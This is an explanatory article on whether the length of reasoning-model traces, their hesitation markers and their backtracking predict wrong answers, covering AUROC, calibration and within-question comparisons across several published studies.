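# Hesitation, backtracking and trace length in reasoning models as predictors of wrong answers

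## Reasoning traces and how a predictor of errors is scored

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long working text, called a trace, before its final answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Some developers train these models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems, mostly in mathematics, whose answers a program can check. Others fine-tune an ordinary language model on traces from a stronger reasoning model.

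Suppose a user asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. An invented trace might run as follows.

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so that makes 53. Wait, 15 and 30 are in both lists, so adding them counts some numbers twice. Drop the 53. There are 6 multiples of 15, and 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Let me check on a smaller range. From 1 to 15 the numbers are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15, which is seven, and 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. Good.

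The model would then reply "47". The word "wait" is a hesitation marker, dropping the 53 is a reversal, and the sum over the smaller range is a check that doesn't change the result. Real traces are far longer. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed each of their three models up to 60,000 tokens per attempt. A token is a word or a piece of one.

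Researchers have tried to predict wrong answers from four features of a reasoning trace. Trace length is the number of tokens or, in some studies, characters. Hesitation markers are words and phrases that signal doubt or a pause, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps". Backtracking means giving up a step, result or approach for another. Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, and it is high where several tokens are about equally likely.

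The four overlap, since a trace with more reversals will usually also be longer and contain more instances of "wait". All rest on the idea that a model that cannot readily find an answer writes more and changes course more often. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) offer a version of this idea for length in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, but they warn that reading "maybe" as doubt risks treating the model as a person. Whether a feature predicts errors is a statistical question and does not depend on what, if anything, the model "feels" when it writes the word.

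Trace length and word counts are usually compared with two other signals, verbalized confidence and sample agreement. Verbalized confidence is how sure a model says it is, in words or as a percentage, when asked. Sample agreement, which much of the literature calls self-consistency, is the share of repeated attempts at one question that reach the most common answer. Verbalized confidence requires changing the prompt, and sample agreement requires generating several full traces. Length and word counts require neither and can be computed by anyone who can see the trace, which is much of their appeal.

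### AUROC, calibration and coverage

A token count, a percentage and an entropy are on different scales. To compare them, most studies report the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(score of wrong > score of right) + ½ · P(score of wrong = score of right)

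An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rate right answers as more doubtful than wrong ones. This formula scores doubt, but many papers score confidence and measure how often the right answer ranks higher. Reversing the sign of the score converts one into the other and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

In an example with five answers, the score is trace length. The two wrong answers have traces of 9,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the three right ones have traces of 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000. That gives six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The 9,000-token trace is longer than all three traces for right answers, and the 4,000-token trace is longer than two of them. The wrong answer has the longer trace in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

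The same number can be calculated from the curve in the name. Suppose a system flags every trace longer than some cut-off, and the cut-off is lowered step by step. At 6,000 tokens, the system flags one of the two wrong answers and no right ones. At 4,500, it also flags the right answer with the 5,000-token trace. At 3,500, it flags both wrong answers and still only one right answer. Plotting the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged gives a stepped curve, and the area under it is again 0.83.

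Each cut-off also fixes the system's coverage, the share of questions it answers without deferring or warning. With no warnings, coverage in the example is 100% and accuracy is 60%. A cut-off of 6,000 tokens leaves four answers unflagged, three of them right, so coverage is 80% and accuracy on those four is 75%. At 3,500 tokens, coverage falls to 40% and accuracy rises to 100%. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) calls accuracy on the unflagged answers "rejection accuracy". A designer has to choose one cut-off, whereas the AUROC combines results from every possible cut-off, including those nobody would choose.

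The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every trace length by ten would not change it. This makes it suitable for token counts, which can't be read directly as probabilities. For the same reason, it does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated system gives 70% confidence to each of many answers, about 70% of them are right.

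A model can be well calibrated without ranking its answers well, and the reverse is also possible. As Devic and colleagues point out, a model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is only 0.5, however, because its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give an example of the reverse from medicine, where other researchers had tested two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million British patients. The models' AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of 20% risk, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and the second would select 206.

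The AUROC also doesn't show what share of warnings are false, since that share depends on how often the model errs. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the example of a classifier that catches 60% of the positives and wrongly flags 40% of the negatives. With ten positives and ten negatives, 60% of its alarms are correct. With five positives and 15 negatives, only 33% are. Here the positives are wrong answers, which become rarer as models improve. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate, it is useful for comparing a signal across models or benchmarks with different accuracies. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* reports that the measure stays mostly flat as the share of positives changes, and recommends it partly for that reason.

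When most scores are tied, an AUROC somewhat above chance can depend on a small minority of answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports values from 0.527 to 0.683 for numerical confidence in small open models, but only 3% to 13% of the responses fell below the top of the scale. The rest shared the top score, so a warning system could not tell them apart. Trace length largely avoids this problem because token counts are seldom tied.

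*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the AUROC is distorted when the predictor's score and the label "correct" both depend on length. A token limit could have this effect. If a trace reaches the limit and breaks off without an answer, the grader marks it wrong, and length then appears to predict an error that the limit caused.

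### Which questions, and which answers

A feature of the trace may predict which questions a model is likely to get wrong, or which of several answers to the same question is wrong. An AUROC computed over a whole benchmark combines both kinds of prediction, so it can be high even if the feature only distinguishes hard questions from easy ones.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, construct a case where a confidence score has a high AUROC but can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, getting the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. The confidence score is 1 for every answer to the easy question and 0 for every answer to the hard one. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question, because all answers to the same question have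 the same score.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula. Let λ be the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. Then

AUROC (pooled) = λ · AUROC (within questions) + (1 − λ) · AUROC (between questions)

Zhou and colleagues give an example with 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 18 of these pairs, both answers are to the same question, so λ, the share of same-question pairs, is 0.18. The within-question AUROC is 0.5 and the between-question AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99. Weighting them by 0.18 and 0.82 gives an overall AUROC of 0.9.

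Real evaluations rely much more on comparisons between questions. Across five reasoning models and three benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues found that about 99% of right–wrong pairs came from different questions, so the within-question term hardly affected the pooled figure. When each question is attempted only once, as is common, λ is exactly zero. Bulut argues that, however high the AUROC, such a study cannot by itself show that a trace holds any information about the attempt beyond what can be inferred from the question alone.

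To isolate that information, researchers use a within-question comparison, in which one model answers the same question many times and its right traces are compared with its wrong ones. Difficulty is then the same for both groups, and a score that depends only on the question gets exactly 0.5. This method can use only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it excludes some of the data. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,290 combinations of model and question, of which 865 qualified. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) uses a looser alternative, comparing attempts at different questions that have the same difficulty score. This keeps more of the data, but its reliability depends on how accurate the difficulty score is.

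A well-calibrated confidence score can still be a poor guide for choosing among answers. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) had nine language models, none trained as a reasoning model, answer questions repeatedly, and then took a vote in which more confident answers counted for more. Of the methods they compared for obtaining confidence, asking the model to state 0 or 1 gave the smallest calibration error, 0.005, but was the least useful for picking an answer. It ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only 52.2% of same-question pairs, and the weighted vote needed only 10% fewer samples than a plain vote to reach the same accuracy. Reading off the probability the model assigned to "1" gave a larger calibration error, 0.030, but ordered 62.3% of the pairs correctly and reduced the samples needed by 46%.

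The accuracy of such a vote is a poor measure of how well the underlying score ranks answers. Zhou and colleagues imagine five answers to one question, four of them sharing the same wrong result. If the right answer scores 2 and each wrong one scores 1, the ranking is perfect, but the wrong result still wins the vote by 4 to 2.

To warn a user about a single answer, a system only needs to know which questions the model is likely to get wrong. Suppose the model fails four times in five on questions of a certain kind, and its traces on them are long. A warning triggered by length will then be right about four times in five on those questions, whether the trace is long because of the question or because something went wrong in that attempt. Information about the attempt would still help on questions the model gets right about half the time, because difficulty alone can't predict those answers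 better than chance. A system needs that information when it must choose among several attempts at the same question, or decide whether a second attempt went better than the first.

If a signal reflects only difficulty, there is an alternative that requires less computation. In one experiment, Bulut predicted success from the model's identity, the benchmark's difficulty rating, the topic and a few surface statistics of the problem text, all available before the model generated any tokens.

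## How strongly trace length predicts a wrong answer

Most published AUROCs for trace length cover whole benchmarks, and they vary widely. Length predicts wrong answers barely better than chance on some multiple-choice questions, but its AUROC is above 0.95 on one set of competition mathematics problems.

### Knowledge questions

Devic and colleagues tested six reasoning models in a paper released in October 2025 and presented at a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. OpenThinker2, iw-SFT, Skywork-OR1 and R1-Distill each have 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while OpenThinker3 and Nemotron have 7 billion. All six are based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family of language models, so the researchers could compare them with related models that had no reasoning training.

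Most of the ten datasets test medical, scientific or general knowledge. One, Folktexts, has questions about outcomes that depend partly on chance, so even an ideal model would often be unsure. Using three different prompts, the researchers asked for the model's confidence as a phrase such as "Highly Likely", as a number from 0 to 100, or alongside a list of five candidate answers.

For OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC of trace length averaged 0.728 over the ten datasets, ranging from 0.616 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, to 0.810 on TriviaQA, a set of free-response trivia questions. It varied widely even among three medical datasets, with 0.795 on MedQA, 0.681 on MediQ and 0.666 on MedMCQA.

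Averaged over datasets and prompts, verbalized confidence came within 0.02 or 0.03 AUROC of trace length in every model. Sequence probability, the probability a model assigns to the whole text it wrote, averaged an AUROC of 0.744 for OpenThinker2-32B, slightly better than trace length. But computing it requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

Trace length and stated confidence complemented each other. Among answers that OpenThinker2-32B gave with the same confidence, those with shorter traces were more often right. Devic and colleagues rescaled both signals to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each dataset, then added them. The sum was the best predictor in 110 of the 120 combinations of four 32B models, ten datasets and three prompts. The rescaling needs no answer key, but it needs a batch of earlier answers from which to compute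 the mean and standard deviation.

Asking a model for its confidence might itself lengthen the trace, especially when the model is unsure. The researchers checked this with a prompt that asked only for an answer, and the AUROC of trace length stayed about the same.

They also describe conditions under which length may fail as a predictor. Their models' accuracy ranged from 37% to 90%, and on harder subsets, where accuracy was low, the AUROC of both length and stated confidence tended to fall. This agrees with earlier work by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, who tested two models on two datasets, one so hard that accuracy stayed below 10%. Because every model in the study is derived from Qwen2.5, some of the findings could be specific to that family.

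*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three newer models, Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Mistral's Magistral 1.1. The test used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: SuperGPQA and TriviaQA, which Devic and colleagues had also used; MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; and Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad problems. Each model answered every question once in each of three runs. Length alone averaged 0.686, and the three models differed little, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The signal therefore also appears outside Qwen2.5 and its descendants.

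Few of the methods that needed more computation did better than a token count in the same comparison. Asking the model in a second pass whether its answer was true scored 0.567. Semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and groups them by meaning, scored 0.678. The researchers' own method, which uses the model's internal states, scored 0.711, 2.5 points more than a token count. TokUR, which runs the model five times, scored 0.696, but it lost 9.4 points when Braun and colleagues compared only outputs of similar length, so much of what it detected was evidently length.

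### How far the lengths overlap

An AUROC around 0.7 leaves many wrong answers with ordinary traces and many right answers with long ones. A simple model shows how many. Suppose the logarithm of trace length follows a bell curve among right answers, and another bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards by d standard deviations, among wrong ones. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. An AUROC of 0.73 corresponds to a shift of 0.87 standard deviations. The median wrong trace is then longer than Φ(0.87), or 81%, of the right ones. A cut-off at that length would flag half of the wrong answers and also 19% of the right ones. At an AUROC of 0.93, a cut-off that caught half of the wrong answers would flag only 2% of the right ones.

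Average lengths are a poor guide to this overlap, and so to how well length picks out wrong answers. In a side experiment, Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with two versions of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO and Dr. GRPO, and then gave it questions from TriviaQA. After GRPO, wrong responses averaged 2,846 characters and right ones 795. The medians were much closer, at 836 and 631, so a minority of extremely long wrong responses must account for most of the gap between the averages. After Dr. GRPO, the averages were only 1,314 and 1,003, yet length was better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.683 compared with 0.643 after GRPO.

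### Competition mathematics

Asaad Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports much higher figures. It covers eight models but only six sets of weights, because Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each count twice, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off. The other four are two sizes of Olmo-3-Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, which always reason, and two sizes of Google's Gemma-3, which according to Althoubi have had no reasoning training. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers. The problems come from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems with open-ended answers. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, offers four options per question, and MMLU-Pro offers ten.

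On the mathematics benchmarks, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965, with the highest value on AMC. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, it ranged from 0.521 to 0.798. The table gives the results for each model on MATH-500 and on the other four benchmarks pooled. Each figure in the last column is the MATH-500 figure minus the loss that Althoubi reports.

| Model | Reasoning | MATH-500 | Other four benchmarks |
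|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | no | 0.929 | 0.709 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | yes | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-3-12B | no | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | yes | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 0.854 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 0.838 | 0.727 |

Trace length predicted wrong answers well on MATH-500, but agreement among sampled answers predicted them better. With reasoning on, agreement among eight answers gave an AUROC of 0.918 for Qwen3-8B and 0.939 for Qwen3-32B, 0.05 to 0.07 higher than trace length, but it required eight times as many traces.

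The table is relevant to a claim by Devic and colleagues that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. In their tests, length had an average AUROC of only 0.558 over ten datasets for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training. Althoubi wrote down in advance that reasoning would tie length more closely to errors, but it did not on MATH-500. The four reasoning models averaged 0.872 and the other four 0.878, and Gemma-3-27B, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest value. Turning reasoning on in the same model raised the AUROC by only 0.030 for Qwen3-8B and 0.011 for Qwen3-32B.

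Models without reasoning training still write out their working on competition problems, so trace length can be measured for them too. On MATH-500, Gemma-3-27B used an average of 771 tokens per problem, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off used 1,200.

The last column of the table gives Devic and colleagues more support. On the other four benchmarks, each of the four reasoning models has a higher figure than any of the four without reasoning. The margin is small, with averages of about 0.75 and 0.72, and pooling four benchmarks of unequal difficulty makes these numbers hard to interpret. Still, the two studies agree better than MATH-500 alone would suggest. Reasoning training isn't necessary for length to predict errors in mathematics, but it may well strengthen the signal elsewhere. Why it would do so is a separate matter, closely related to question difficulty.

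### Answer format as an explanation

Althoubi proposes that answer format explains why the two studies differ. On this account, responses to knowledge and multiple-choice questions vary little in length, so length is of little use for predicting errors. Responses to open-ended mathematics problems run from a few lines to many pages, and their length increases with difficulty across that range. Devic and colleagues' figures would then be typical of their kind of benchmark, since nearly all of them fall within Althoubi's range for multiple-choice questions.

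Multiple choice also limits what any signal can achieve, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, which gives K = (a − c) / (1 − c). Even a perfect signal can only separate the answers the model knew from the ones it guessed. It can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so for those pairs it does no better than a coin toss. The highest AUROC it can reach is

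ceiling = K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond correctly, where chance is 25%. By this calculation, it answered about 18% of the questions correctly without guessing, and 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. No signal could then have an AUROC above 0.735. Althoubi uses the formula to judge sample agreement, but the same argument applies to trace length.

However, guessing can't explain the whole difference between formats. MMLU-Pro has ten options and the models do fairly well on it, so the ceiling on that benchmark is at least 0.98 for all eight. Length reached at most 0.798 on either multiple-choice benchmark.

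There are other reasons to doubt that format is the decisive variable. All three of Althoubi's open-ended benchmarks are mathematics, so the contrast could reflect the subject as much as the form of the answer. In Devic and colleagues' results for OpenThinker2-32B, the open-ended TriviaQA ranks first at 0.810, as the format account predicts, but its questions need no long derivations, and two multiple-choice sets, MedQA (0.795) and MMLU (0.787), are close behind. SuperGPQA, also multiple choice, reaches only 0.616, so the multiple-choice sets differ far more from each other than the best of them differ from TriviaQA. A more cautious reading is that trace length predicts wrong answers well when a benchmark mixes questions that need very different amounts of work, and that open-ended mathematics benchmarks usually do.

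A grading flaw makes the gap between formats look smaller than it is. Gemma-3 sometimes answered multiple-choice questions with a computed value instead of an option letter, and the grader marked these responses wrong. They were longer than average, which raises the apparent AUROC of length on multiple choice. For Gemma-3-12B, they made up 7% of responses on GPQA-Diamond and 5% on MMLU-Pro.

### From one benchmark to another

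Trace length predicted wrong answers less well on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500, with AUROC lower by 0.079 to 0.220 depending on the model. The drop was smallest for Olmo-3-Think-32B and largest for Gemma-3-27B, the model with the highest score on MATH-500. Of four representative signals, only length got worse in every model. Sample agreement got worse in seven of the eight models, and a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal states, got worse in six. A signal based on log-probability improved in six. Althoubi concludes that length is the least portable of the signals measured.

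Althoubi describes this as the loss when a signal fitted on one benchmark is applied to another. Althoubi trained the probe on MATH-500, but a raw token count needs no training, so for length the loss is just the difference between its AUROC on MATH-500 and on the other four benchmarks. Of the 671 problems in those four, 498 are multiple choice, so the loss and the effect of answer format are largely the same finding.

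Traces of similar length can also go with quite different error rates on different benchmarks, which an AUROC doesn't show. A warning threshold chosen on one benchmark would therefore be badly placed on another. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B wrote about 10,400 tokens per problem on AMC and got 10% wrong, while on GPQA-Diamond it wrote about 9,500 and got 37% wrong. It wrote about 5,300 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 4,900 on MMLU-Pro, with error rates of 4% and 17%.

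Trace length differs even more between models. On MATH-500, Olmo-3-Think-7B used 6,105 tokens per problem, about eight times as many as Gemma-3-27B. A 3,000-token trace would be short for Olmo and very long for Gemma, so any cut-off has to be specific to both the model and the kind of question.

### Long traces that end in right answers

In some models, the longest traces are not the least accurate. Zhai, Yan and colleagues tested four reasoning models on 150 MATH-500 problems, three times each, in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026). The models were DeepSeek-R1; R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces; QwQ-32B; and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, far more than any model in the other three studies. All the models in the four studies have open weights, so none of the length figures comes from a closed commercial model.

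The researchers sorted each model's 450 traces by length and divided them into ten groups of 45. The table gives the percentage of right answers in each group.

| Group | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-7B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 80 | 84 | 84 | 93 |
| 2 | 91 | 71 | 84 | 100 |
| 3 | 93 | 91 | 80 | 89 |
| 4 | 93 | 84 | 93 | 78 |
| 5 | 84 | 87 | 80 | 76 |
| 6 | 84 | 69 | 73 | 76 |
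| 7 | 84 | 73 | 76 | 71 |
| 8 | 80 | 76 | 67 | 76 |
| 9 | 62 | 51 | 67 | 69 |
| 10 (longest) | 44 | 24 | 73 | 84 |

The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled version, R1-Distill-7B, drops steeply on the longest traces. In the longest group, DeepSeek-R1 got 44% right and R1-Distill-7B got 24%. Up to the eighth group, accuracy varied without a comparable fall, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on its very shortest traces than on somewhat longer ones. For these two models, length mainly helps predict a wrong answer when it is extreme.

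QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking show no such drop, but their accuracy in the last group is still 20 and 16 points below its peak, respectively. Zhai and colleagues call the effect weaker in QwQ and essentially absent in Qwen3, which their figures don't fully support. Accuracy in Qwen3 fell from 100% in the second group to 69% in the ninth, then recovered to 84% in the last. The recovery could be chance, because it amounts to seven more right answers (38 against 31) and the observations are not independent, with three traces per problem.

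Treating traces in the same group as tied gives rough AUROC estimates of 0.69 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.70 for R1-Distill-7B, 0.63 for Qwen3 and 0.60 for QwQ. The models differ less in AUROC than the last row of the table suggests, because the steep drop in DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-7B affects only the longest fifth of the traces, while the gradual decline in QwQ and Qwen3 runs through most of them. Some of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers also have very short traces, which lowers its AUROC.

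Zhai and colleagues suggest that long traces have different causes in different models. In DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled version, an unusually long trace is a sign that the model is struggling with the problem. QwQ and Qwen3 routinely produce long traces, and much of the extra text repeats or checks finished work. As evidence, the researchers took traces that reached the right answer, cut them off after each step, and made the model answer immediately. They then measured how much of the trace came after the first point where the model could answer correctly. On MATH-500 that share was 91% for both QwQ and Qwen3, 69% for DeepSeek-R1 and 61% for R1-Distill-7B. A model that can solve a problem without any trace will also answer correctly at the first cut, so these figures may overstate how much of the text only repeated or checked finished work.

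Three traces from DeepSeek-R1 show that a long trace can end in a right answer, even in a model where length usually predicts errors. One problem asks for the domain of log x². The first step was enough to answer it, but the model wrote another 85, in which it rederived the result many times and considered which base the logarithm had. On a problem about seating people around a circular table, it wrote 140 more steps after a sufficient first one. The third trace, on converting a number between bases, had 45 steps and needed all of them. A token count can't distinguish a long calculation from repeated checking, or either of them from a search that is making no progress.

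These results are hard to reconcile with Althoubi's. Both studies included Qwen3 models and used MATH-500 with open-ended answers, so answer format can't explain the difference. With reasoning on, the AUROC of length was 0.87 for Althoubi's two Qwen3 models and only about 0.63 for Zhai and colleagues' one. Accuracy also differed, at about 96% and 81% respectively, a large gap for related models on the same kind of problem. The studies used different checkpoints and samples of problems, and the token limit or the grading may also have contributed.

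### Traces that reach the token limit

Errors caused by a token limit make length look more predictive than it is, but the size of this effect is easy to bound. Let t be the share of wrong answers that come from truncated traces. These traces have the maximum length, so they count as longer than practically every right trace. If A is the measured AUROC and A′ is the AUROC for the remaining wrong answers, then

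A = t + (1 − t) · A′, and so A′ = (A − t) / (1 − t)

Althoubi set a generous limit of 32,768 tokens. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B reached the limit in 0.55% of its attempts at MATH-500 and answered 4.3% of all attempts wrong, so truncation can explain at most 13% of its errors. Removing the truncated attempts would lower the AUROC from 0.868 to about 0.85. Gemma-3-27B has the highest AUROC of all the models, and truncation contributes almost nothing to it, because the model reached the limit in fewer than one attempt in a thousand but got 10% wrong.

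AIME differs because its problems are harder and the traces much longer. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on hit the length limit in 9.2% of attempts and got 28% wrong, so up to a third of its errors could be truncations. At that rate, if trace length had a measured AUROC of 0.85 across all errors, its AUROC for the other errors would be only 0.78. High AUROCs for length on the hardest mathematics benchmarks need correcting for truncation before being compared with figures from elsewhere.

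Zhai and colleagues state a limit of 8,192 tokens, a quarter of Althoubi's. The longest group of DeepSeek-R1 traces averaged 4,525 words, and mathematical text uses many tokens per word, so many of those traces may have reached the limit. Truncation could then explain part of the sharp drop in DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled version. For Qwen3, however, the longest group averaged 8,898 words, which can't fit into 8,192 tokens. Either the limit did not apply to that model's traces or the lengths are not in words. If the limit applied to only some of the models, the contrast between the two pairs may be due as much to the set-up as to how the models reason.

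Truncation can't fully explain the link between length and errors. Braun and colleagues removed every truncated output, and any output they couldn't extract an answer from, before computing their scores. Length still averaged 0.686 across their three models, not far below the 0.728 it scored for OpenThinker2-32B on Devic and colleagues' datasets.

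## Whether length only reflects question difficulty

The main objection to using trace length as a predictor is that it may only reflect question difficulty. If reasoning models write longer traces on hard questions and also get those questions wrong more often, wrong answers will have longer traces on average, even if length doesn't predict which attempts at the same question are wrong.

A variant of Zhou and colleagues' two-question example shows how trace length can predict wrong answers across questions but not within them. The model answers each question ten times. On the easy question, every trace is 2,000 tokens long and nine answers are right. On the hard question, every trace is 10,000 tokens long and three answers are right. Pairing each of the eight wrong answers with each of the twelve right ones gives 96 pairs. The wrong answer has the longer trace in 63 pairs and the shorter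 one in 3. The other 30 pairs are ties because both answers are to the same question. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (63 + 15) / 96, or 0.81, but within each question it is 0.5.

An AUROC of 0.81 matches the highest that Devic and colleagues obtained from trace length with OpenThinker2-32B on any of their ten datasets. A pooled AUROC that high is therefore possible even if length carries no information about the attempt.

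*Mat-Pref* (2026), a study of reasoning about inorganic materials, reports that wrong traces averaged 1,764 characters and right ones 1,712, and that accuracy fell as traces grew longer. It does not establish whether the shorter traces reflect confident reasoning or just easier questions.

### Do harder questions draw longer traces?

Most of the evidence supports the premise that harder questions lead to longer traces. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), responses to MATH-500 problems grew longer as the official difficulty level rose from 1 to 5. Devic and colleagues found the same pattern among right answers alone, so the higher error rate on hard questions does not fully explain it. *m2sv* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning with maps and street views, sorted its questions into easy, medium and hard by how long people took to answer them. Gemini 3 Pro's traces lengthened at each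 level, while those of Qwen3-VL-235B increased less regularly.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, dispute that trace length reflects difficulty. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with a record of how A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, solved it. The number of operations A* needs is an exact measure of a maze's difficulty. On new mazes of the kind used in training, the model's trace length roughly followed that measure. On mazes built by other methods, the relation weakened, and for one type it disappeared. On open grids with no walls, the easiest problems, some traces ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens without reaching a solution.

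The researchers conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it needs. But distance from the training data is also a property of the question, so length could still reflect only question difficulty. The open grids were easy for A* but hard for the model, which solved only 5 of 100. Long traces on them fit this explanation well if "hard" means hard for the model.

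With that meaning, the second premise is true almost by definition. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a model could write longer traces on hard questions and also write longer traces in its failed attempts at a question than in its correct ones. Testing this requires repeated attempts at the same question.

### Repeated attempts at the same question

Such an effect would barely change a pooled AUROC. In Zhou and colleagues' evaluations, about 1% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer come from the same question. At 1%, raising the within-question AUROC from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.003.

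Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, compared short and long traces on the same questions. They sampled 20 answers per question from each of four open models, using 90 competition mathematics problems and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. For each question they took the answer with the shortest trace, the one with the longest, and a random one. They left out traces that the model had not finished within 32,768 tokens, so the token limit can't account for the results. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

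| Model | Maths: shortest | Maths: random | Maths: longest | GPQA: shortest | GPQA: random | GPQA: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

The longest trace for a question was much less likely to end in a right answer than a random one. For DeepSeek-R1-0528 on mathematics, the error rate was 41% for the longest trace and 22% for a random trace. If length depended only on the question, the three columns for each subject would be equal apart from chance.

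Trace length is most informative for the longest traces. In three of the four models, choosing the shortest trace instead of a random one raised accuracy on mathematics by only 2 to 5 points, whereas choosing the longest lowered it by 12 to 19. For the fourth model, Nemotron-Super-49B, both differences were large. The small gains from choosing the shortest trace are also uncertain, because each of the three competitions has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. On one of the competitions, AIME 2025, QwQ-32B did worse with its shortest traces than with random ones.

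Hassid and colleagues also divided the questions into three equal groups by how often the model answered them correctly. The next table shows average trace lengths in thousands of tokens, with right answers before the slash and wrong answers after it. A dash means the model made no errors in that group.

| Model | Maths: easy | Maths: medium | Maths: hard | GPQA: medium | GPQA: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
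| Nemotron-Super-49B | 5.3 / 11.1 | 11.4 / 17.1 | 12.4 / 16.8 | 6.2 / 7.8 | 7.1 / 6.9 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 4.9 / 13.7 | 10.9 / 17.3 | 14.4 / 15.8 | 6.4 / 7.9 | 8.3 / 7.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.4 / – | 14.8 / 21.6 | 19.1 / 22.8 | 8.9 / 13.0 | 11.1 / 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 13.0 / – | 15.3 / 20.9 | 23.0 / 31.7 | 10.9 / 16.0 | 17.9 / 17.9 |

On mathematics, wrong answers have longer traces than right ones in every difficulty group where the model made errors. This comparison controls for difficulty less tightly than the first table does, because questions in the same group still differ in difficulty. More of the wrong answers come from the harder questions, which should exaggerate the gap in length. On the hardest GPQA questions, however, the gap disappears or slightly reverses. Lucky guesses are a plausible reason, since they will make up many of the right answers in that group.

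Yi, Wang and Li (2025) report an even larger gap in *ShorterBetter* for two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems and discarded problems that a model always or never solved. Wrong answers averaged 5,541 more tokens than right answers to the same problem for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 5,910 more for the 7-billion-parameter model.

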